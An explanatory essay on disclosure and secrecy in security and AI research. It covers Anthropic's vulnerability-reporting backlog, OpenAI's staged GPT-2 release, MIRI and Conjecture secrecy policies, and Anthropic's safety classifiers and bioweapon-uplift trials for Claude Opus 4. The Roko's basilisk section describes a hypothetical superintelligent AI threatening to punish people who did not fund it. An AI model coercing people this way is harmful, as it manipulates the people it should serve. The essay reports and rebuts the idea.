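Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. In the ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

The figure of 217 is probably too low, since Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. The ledger may lag because Anthropic waits after a patch before revealing the details. In May the dashboard showed 97 patched out of 1,596, or about 6%, as quoted on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). The share of flaws patched has roughly doubled since then, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

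VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treated the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic, however, defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis for a German news site, also found that part of VulnCheck's criticism did not fit the dashboard. He added that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The duplicates are weak evidence that similar models tend to find the same flaws, which would make a rival more likely to rediscover them.

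The criticism about quality is stronger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck examined, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. The reports came through a service that sends findings to maintainers without an outside check, so they do not directly contradict the 94.2% figure. That figure is also generous, because it includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix.

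The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. In September, among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. A maintainer who sorts reports by Claude's rating would learn very little about which to read first.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. But reports that are better on average do not help a volunteer maintainer much if their number grows even faster. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November went to maintainers directly, without review by an outside firm.

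This is why an evidence threshold has become more valuable. Suppose a maintainer can check ten reports a week but receives 50, of which five are real. Checking ten at random will turn up one real flaw on average. If the project accepts only reports with a working demonstration, it might receive five, of which four are real, and the maintainer can check them all. The rule excludes one real flaw, but the maintainer finds four instead of one.

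Under this threshold, whoever reports a flaw must prove it, which is fairer now that AI can do much of that work. Project Zero already reports only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, and Silvanovich says vendors may reasonably treat weaker reports differently. The drawback is that a real flaw can stay private for longer only because nobody has had time to confirm it. Anthropic's shorter deadlines, for example, do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

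Anthropic says that it and its partners also know of many confirmed bugs that they have not yet reported because they lack the capacity. This is the opposite of coordinated disclosure, because the people who could fix the flaws don't know about them. The delay in sharing the botulinum strain likewise kept it from people who could have helped address the hazard.

### When the fix does not come

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each month of independently finding a particular flaw. If the maintainer takes a month to fix it, the flaw has a 95% chance of staying secret until then. If the fix takes a year, that chance falls to about 54% (0.95^12), and users have no warning in the meantime.

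The size of the backlog matters even at the old rates of rediscovery. If the 4,866 flaws in VulnCheck's count stayed unfixed for a year, about 280 would be rediscovered at RAND's rate of 5.76%, and more than 1,000 at the rate Herr and colleagues found for Android. Most of the finders might be harmless, and some of the reports are probably false, but the rate for AI-assisted searches could easily be higher than both of these.

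Attackers do not seem to have used many of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. The figure is reassuring about the flaws on that list, but it is weak evidence about the thousands still under embargo, and an effective embargo would also keep the number low.

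When a flaw takes a long time to fix, the case for keeping it secret weakens, but publishing it is still risky. Publication lets some users switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers who would never have found it. A deadline helps most when the threat of publication gets the flaw fixed in time. Large companies can hire people or reorganise to meet it, but a volunteer with a full-time job often can't. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

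Extra help with repairs would therefore do more for these projects than a stricter deadline. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and says it agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending large batches. In November it admitted that it had let the 90-day deadline pass without publishing some high- and critical-severity flaws. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, and plans to start publishing those reports in January 2027.

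## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure AI laboratory, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce false news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security, where researchers delay publicizing a flaw to give developers time to fix it. No software fix could stop readers from believing a false story, so OpenAI planned to use the delay to study the danger and warn people about it.

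GPT-2 is a *language model*, a program that continues any passage a user types in by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the company trained it on 8 million web pages. The full version had about 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. The method was familiar, but the output was unusually long and coherent for the time. The model still repeated itself and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

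OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, along with some of the code and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger versions. Other laboratories could therefore see roughly how to build GPT-2, but they would have to collect the data and find the computing power themselves.

### What OpenAI knew in February

OpenAI's public evidence was mostly sample texts that its staff had picked by hand. In the best-known one, GPT-2 continued a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and about half the attempts on popular subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. OpenAI had also *fine-tuned* (further trained) a version on Amazon reviews so that it would write reviews with a chosen star rating.

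These samples demonstrated that GPT-2 could write plausible text, but OpenAI only argued that this could cause harm. The samples could not show whether spammers would find the model cheaper than their existing methods, whether propagandists were short of writers, or whether readers would act on what they read. OpenAI's policy director at the time later conceded much of this in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), writing that the company had not done enough experiments to justify each misuse it predicted, and had done none at all for impersonation.

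OpenAI's own staff made the decision. Several outside academics commented on a draft of the announcement, but no independent body reviewed it. According to Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on anonymous interviews, staff became worried after trying the model themselves. Some urged a senior colleague not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted AI researchers to practise withholding before a much more dangerous model existed. In January 2019 a Google blog post mentioned generating "realistic, long articles" as an exciting application, and OpenAI wanted to raise the risks before its competitors shaped the discussion.

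OpenAI said openly that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

### The four stages

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Announced GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with partners, and published sample outputs |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month report and a model-sharing agreement |
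| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI initially listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It first described the plan as a *staged release* in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so outsiders did not know whether they would ever get the full model.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May partly because it thought many other groups could already train something similar, although it considered this version riskier than the smallest one. It also weighed how much human help the model needed to generate text, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and whether anyone was misusing the version already available.

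### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles that GPT-2 had generated. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the samples and selected some to show to readers. This made the test realistic for a propagandist using the model's help, but weaker evidence about spam that nobody checks before sending. The test also did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's opinions or behaviour.

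The Cornell researchers later compared different sizes of the model. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But the previous increase was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million version. Comparing each model only with the previous one can make every step look small even when the total change is large.

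To investigate how extremists might use GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that it could produce synthetic propaganda for each. They had demonstrated, in a test setting, one of the misuses that OpenAI feared but had supported only by argument. They did not show that extremist groups wanted such a tool or that its output would win them recruits.

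Detection was difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human posts would flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones. About five-sixths of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect.

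Two other partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the model's biases and the detection of fine-tuned versions. Meanwhile, OpenAI watched for misuse. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

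### Replications

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI education group fast.ai, estimated that replicating GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 for a month of rented computing, and perhaps twice that after trial and error (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, 2019). He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

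The price was less of a barrier than it looked, because Google was giving researchers free computing. One replicator told Shevlane that Google wanted more published research that used its chips. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, used about $43,000 worth of this free computing and about 200 hours of his time. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind.

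Jack Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers called Leahy the next day. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, which made Leahy take them more seriously but did not persuade him. Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI. The researcher told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that AI researchers needed a custom of letting each other take time over potentially dangerous work. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private, because he did not want to become known as the first person to break that custom.

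Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than the original, so keeping it private did little to protect the public. The episode is more useful as an example of how to reduce the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI had no power over Leahy, but he had announced his plan in advance and was willing to listen.

Two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, gave no such warning. On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, and on 22 August Gokaslan and Cohen released one. Their model scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explained that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate, and that they wanted others to be able to build on theirs. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, mostly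 on experiments that did not improve the model. Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate GPT-2 for under $10,000.

In September the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion parameters that gave users more control over the style and subject of the text. Shevlane judged the staged release a "partial success" that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

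OpenAI still withheld its full model for almost 11 weeks after the Brown release. The delay can't have prevented much misuse, since anyone could download a near equivalent. OpenAI said it was completing its original plan so that the field would have a test case. That reason fits its symbolic motive better than its fear of immediate harm.

### Publicity, access and the size of the danger

Many academics accused OpenAI of withholding the model to generate publicity. Their suspicion was understandable, since some journalists had tried GPT-2 before most researchers could, and OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit structure and raising money. But the publicity is poor evidence about whether OpenAI's fear was sincere because, as Shevlane pointed out, a laboratory can hardly warn that its model has a dangerous new ability without also claiming credit for a breakthrough.

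The attention the announcement drew seems to have encouraged independent researchers while making companies more cautious. Leahy said that making GPT-2 off limits made it more enticing, and Clark later suspected that fewer people would have replicated it if OpenAI had released it. But the AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back their larger models out of respect for OpenAI's schedule. The chipmaker NVIDIA published the training code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but withheld the model itself, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

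Researchers had a stronger complaint about access. OpenAI named only four outside groups as partners. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI wanted to study machine-written disinformation, but OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of a smaller version, so they built their own model, Grover, in about two months. In their tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The Brown graduates had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get it. Sharing the model more widely under contract might have prevented two of the replications OpenAI was worried about, though each extra recipient would have made a leak more likely.

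OpenAI's defenders could reply that the delay gave people time to study how to detect generated text. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that the delay mainly slowed this research, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text. Zellers found something similar with Grover. OpenAI partly met this objection in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts from each version, including the unreleased ones. Researchers could train detectors on these samples, but they couldn't test how well a detector worked when someone changed the way the model produced text.

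The AI researcher Hugh Zhang thought the danger was overstated. In *OpenAI*, an appeal for release published in The Gradient, he compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did limited damage because everyone knows that people can alter photographs. He concluded that public awareness was a better defence than secrecy. He also accused OpenAI of showing unusually good samples, but corrected this after learning that he had looked at the wrong set. The unselected texts were much closer in quality to the chosen ones than he had thought.

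*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's comparison also leaves out a drawback of awareness, which is that people who learn to distrust everything they read may reject true reports too.

Clark's main defence was that the field needed practice. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a helpful precedent. Clark's argument is reasonable, but practising on a fairly harmless model can also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

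### What the absence of misuse shows

OpenAI's monitoring alone cannot show whether the caution was needed. As with software flaws under embargo, OpenAI would have seen no misuse of the full model whether withholding worked or nobody wanted to misuse it. The smaller versions are a slightly better test, because people could misuse them and apparently did not. But their text was less convincing, and the 774-million-parameter version had been public for only 11 weeks when OpenAI reported its finding.

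Misuse is also hard to detect, since a competent spammer would not disclose that GPT-2 wrote the text. Suppose there was a 30% chance that someone was misusing the model, and a 20% chance that OpenAI would notice if so. Finding no evidence of misuse should lower the estimate only from 30% to about 26%.

The period after November 2019 is more informative, because anyone could then use the full model. Clark wrote in 2024 that all the misuses OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later. He thought the effects had so far been less significant than expected. The most disruptive use was probably low-grade text that people published to make money, which OpenAI had not predicted. Clark also concluded that misuse spread when the tools became very easy to use, whereas OpenAI had imagined opponents as skilled as itself.

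This suggests that OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about how soon they would matter. Clark's account is fairly credible because he was criticising a decision he helped make, but it is one person's judgement, not a measurement of spam or propaganda. It also predates the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026, so it cannot show how serious machine-written influence has become.

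Clark also estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. That is a strong argument against withholding such a model permanently, but OpenAI was only trying to delay the full release by some months.

### Staged release after GPT-2

In 2021 OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Outsiders began using CLIP to steer programs that generate pictures, which OpenAI had given little thought to. An employee told Shevlane that this use was informing the company's later thinking. CLIP is a better example than GPT-2 of what a laboratory can learn between stages.

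*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. OpenAI approved the outside research on its own model, and its partners might worry about losing access if they published unflattering results. A board would reduce that worry and could admit researchers the company would rather avoid.

By 2023 staged release was a recognised option but had no standard timetable. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. It also described a case in which staged release failed. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked the model after 12 days.

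OpenAI could not recall any version of GPT-2 that people had downloaded. The company kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved users send it text over the internet. This let OpenAI watch how people used the model and cut off anyone who misused it. Companies still rely on this kind of control for the restricted models of 2025–2026. According to Shevlane, the GPT-3 arrangement also brought in outside researchers more easily than the GPT-2 partnerships had.

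## AI safety ideas kept private, 2010–2026

OpenAI could learn something about the danger of GPT-2 by running it and showing people the output. AI safety researchers have also withheld ideas that nobody could test this way, including a philosophical argument and some early theories about how to build AI. The only evidence that these ideas were dangerous was argument, and secrecy kept that argument from many of the people who might have found a flaw in it.

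### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko imagined a well-meaning superintelligent AI that would want people to have built it as soon as possible. Such an AI might commit to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to donate before the AI existed. Roko thought the AI would particularly target those who had considered this argument, and concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasoned this way. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

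Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change when they built it, so carrying out the threat would waste resources. *Roko's Basilisk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site closely tied to LessWrong, adds that some theories of rational choice, including one Yudkowsky had proposed, allow an agent to honour a promise or threat that no longer benefits it. Even then, the blackmail would require the victim to know the AI's reasoning in great detail, and people could protect themselves by resolving to ignore all such threats.

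Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for about five years. He wrote at the time that the post might give people nightmares and might give a future AI a motive to carry out the threat, though he doubted that anyone knew enough for that to happen. Only argument supported the threat from a future AI, but Roko had reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was already having terrible nightmares. This report of actual harm was second-hand, and the person was anonymous.

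From 2014, Yudkowsky explained more fully on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument but had feared that somebody might repair it. He argued that because reading it could not benefit anyone, "its probability of being true was irrelevant". In the rough test above, this sets *C*, what is lost by withholding, at zero, so even a tiny chance of harm justifies deletion. He was recalling events after years of mockery, and he admitted that his original comment had not clearly distinguished believing the argument from fearing a repaired version.

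The ban also did some harm, because it stopped LessWrong users from explaining why they rejected the argument. Within months an anonymous wiki editor wrote that they "really do believe" it. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, whose editors mistook Roko's criticism of Yudkowsky's plans for an attempt to promote them. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. It later became celebrity news, in articles such as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

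The ban also provoked a protest. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a LessWrong user pledged to answer each act of censorship by raising the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0001%. A rule against discussing imaginary blackmail had led to an actual attempt at blackmail, though the user probably could not have carried out the threat.

The Alignment Forum entry blames the ban for spreading the idea. The ban convincingly explains why so many people misunderstood what LessWrong users believed. Its contribution to the basilisk's fame is less clear, since a story about a vengeful AI might have spread anyway. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because people rarely write about deleted posts that stayed forgotten. Yudkowsky might have done better to delete the post without comment, or to leave it up and let commenters refute it.

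### MIRI's private research

Yudkowsky's institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The announcement, which Soares wrote with colleagues, does not mention outside review of the policy.

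Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said the institute had earlier "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering.

In its new, more ambitious research, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train modern AI systems. It hoped to find a method whose workings people could understand and direct. MIRI published these general aims but withheld the technical details.

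Soares used two comparisons to explain why MIRI's work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which keeps track of errors but does not make computers any faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. They might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. In that case, publishing them might help someone build dangerous AI years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had, and that this called for caution and possibly "very long delays".

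He also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders had found MIRI's earlier theories useful. He said that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they would first have to consider whether an idea was safe to publish. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and decide later whether to publish it.

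Sharing within MIRI also had limits. A former researcher recalled that staff were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were meant to ask an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is one person's memory, possibly of the period before the announcement, but if it is accurate, the rule would have discouraged the conversations that the 2018 policy was supposed to encourage. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* suggests that the best researchers could join one organisation and share their work with each other but not with outsiders, but says that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role.

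Soares said he expected that MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and that researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the research would still go faster overall.

### What MIRI reported afterwards

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making "steady progress" on the private research but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

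Outsiders had not seen the work, so they could not help him find out. They also could not learn which approaches had failed, so another group might repeat them. MIRI's reason for withholding could still apply to some of the work, since research that fails to make AI safe may contain an idea that makes it more capable. But the failure weakens the case for keeping all of it secret, and a partial account of what went wrong might have been useful at little risk.

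MIRI still raised money despite its secrecy, at least in the short term. It received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Smaller donors had less information about its work. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, including at least the hours spent on anything too dangerous to describe. Duncan Sabien, an employee speaking for himself, replied that MIRI did not publish such lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI.

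Sabien also called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. His dates are slightly later than those of the project Soares wrote about, so he may have meant different work. An outsider who doesn't know what the idea was cannot tell whether the push was a sensible bet that failed or a poor one.

By then *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had shifted MIRI's main priorities to policy and public communication, because its leaders doubted that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. MIRI now hoped to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and thought candid public argument was a good way to do so.

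### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, later ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, set out rules for handling ideas that might speed up the development of highly capable AI.

| Level | Who could know | How a project moved to the next, more open level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agreed |
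| Private | Listed groups, such as another safety laboratory | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed |
| Public | Anyone | Already fully open, and Conjecture assumed this was irreversible |

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Anyone who leaked one on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job. Staff could say only that they were working on something secret, and ideally would not know how many secret projects existed. The company treated its interest in a published technique for training AI faster as a possible secret, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

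Conjecture justified the lists with a probability calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. With five people, it is 77%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why telling everyone in a company is risky. Keeping the lists short also means that they usually include few critics.

Work could be kept secret on very little evidence. Any new project that "could conceivably" lead to more capable AI was to start as a secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing a request for secrecy. Releasing work was much harder because any one project member could block publication before outsiders saw it. Individual vetoes like this tend to suppress harmless research.

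Asking outsiders was still a better safeguard than any MIRI had announced. The people Conjecture was considering included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher. The two disagreed about a good deal, but everyone suggested was from AI safety, so the panel might have shared the field's assumptions about which ideas were dangerous. Later proposals for review committees face the same problem.

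### Whether secrecy helps research

MIRI's claim that privacy helps people think is based on its researchers' own reports that they could brainstorm more freely in closed rooms and on closed retreats. This is believable, but MIRI published no measurements. In 2020 it noted that small research retreats seemed unusually productive and presumed that much of this came from their novelty and short duration. Some of the benefit that researchers attributed to privacy may therefore have come from other features of the retreats.

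Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI for years, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) after the institute closed his team. He said that secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets, and his impression was that this slows it considerably. He also recalled that staff expected something to happen if they found a good enough idea, although it was never clear to him what. He still thought some dangerous work should stay private.

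Both accounts could be right, because a researcher may benefit from a week without critics but suffer from several years without them. Neither account compares similar public and private projects. MIRI's failed project does not settle the question either, since ambitious public research often fails too.

The claim that outsiders cannot assess secret research has better support. MIRI reported steady progress and later failure, both times without publishing the work behind the report. It is harder to show that secrecy makes weak ideas look stronger, but the incentive is clear enough, because a researcher can gain a reputation from a secret theory without ever answering a hostile expert. A trusted critic could reduce this problem by reading the idea in confidence and publishing only a verdict.

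### Whether a small speed-up is worth preventing

The main safety argument for withholding ideas is that nobody can take back a shared idea that makes AI more capable, and even a small speed-up would leave less time to make AI safe. But safety researchers also lose time they cannot recover when they work without each other's ideas.

Suppose that publishing an idea has a 5% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 60 days, an expected loss of three days. If publication would also save safety researchers a week of work on average, they gain four days overall. If the chance of a speed-up is 20%, the expected loss is 12 days and they are better off keeping the idea private. People who disagree about withholding often disagree about these guesses, and neither MIRI nor Conjecture published evidence that could narrow the range of plausible values.

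*My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes the more extreme view that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everyone knows it, and that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone understands it. But small groups can sometimes keep secrets, as IBM's team and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis for about 16 years. The second claim is also doubtful, because knowing how a weapon works does not always provide a defence. Still, keeping an idea secret has limited effect because others may rediscover it, especially when it follows from published work, as Google's quantum circuits did.

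### Publication rules at the large AI companies

Large AI companies have also become more secretive, for reasons that often have little to do with safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind modern language models.

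The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, attributed the change largely to competition. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that they also said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. The head of the startup Iris.ai warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) that the rules would stifle innovation.

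A commercial embargo can slow the spread of new methods, which is what MIRI wanted. But hiding a model's weaknesses deprives people of information they need to judge its safety. Companies also have a reason to describe commercial secrecy as caution, so a claim that an idea is too dangerous to publish deserves more scrutiny when publication would help a competitor.

OpenAI became slightly more open in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal measurements of progress in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The scores measure how well each model predicts text, and lower is better. 央广网, the website of China National Radio, reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that models scoring below 0.8 had begun to make breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity.

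Pachocki wanted the industry to use such scores in setting shared safety standards, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that companies would agree on common limits. Scores reveal much less about how to build a model than a paper on its design. Publishing them might still encourage competitors to catch up, but companies can hardly agree to limit progress they keep secret from each other.

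## AI models restricted as a precaution, 2025–2026

A company that keeps an AI model on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can block the model's answers on a few subjects or limit which customers can use it, and can loosen either restriction later. In May 2025 Anthropic blocked some of Claude Opus 4's answers about biology, without knowing whether the model could help anyone make a weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, after its tests showed that the model could break into widely used software.

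### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, tied each model's protections to the harm it could help someone cause. Until May 2025, all the company's models ran under a baseline called AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 protections were for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be well below that level of capability. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, and applied the protections anyway.

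A company can meet this low evidence threshold by failing to establish that a model is safe. Anthropic also had a practical motive. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them with use. OpenAI had also wanted practice when it held back GPT-2, but Anthropic released its new model to customers immediately.

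The evidence about Opus 4 was indirect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards.

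Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was therefore acceptable, but the company thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with such small groups. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the ratio would have been above 3. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical mistake.

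Other tests were just as hard to interpret. Anthropic set two long virology exercises, on which a score below 50% would be reassuring and one above 80% would be a sign that the model had the worrying ability. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's specialists thought that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that it still made errors that would have stopped many people.

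Anthropic's staff wrote the assessment, and a second internal team criticised it. The company consulted outside experts on the results, but its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the decision.

The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block certain answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to block long series of useful steps rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions, a form of tiered access. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, because a thief with a copy could run it without the classifiers.

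In the rough test above, *C* was small because almost everyone could use Opus 4 almost as before, although classifiers block some legitimate questions and need extra computing power. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a restriction like that, but the same evidence would have been a much weaker reason to withhold the whole model from the public. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

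### A trial in a real laboratory

Anthropic acknowledged that written plans were a much weaker guide than real-world work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the feared situation. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory during the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with access to AI tools blocked.

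The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The judges did not know who had used AI.

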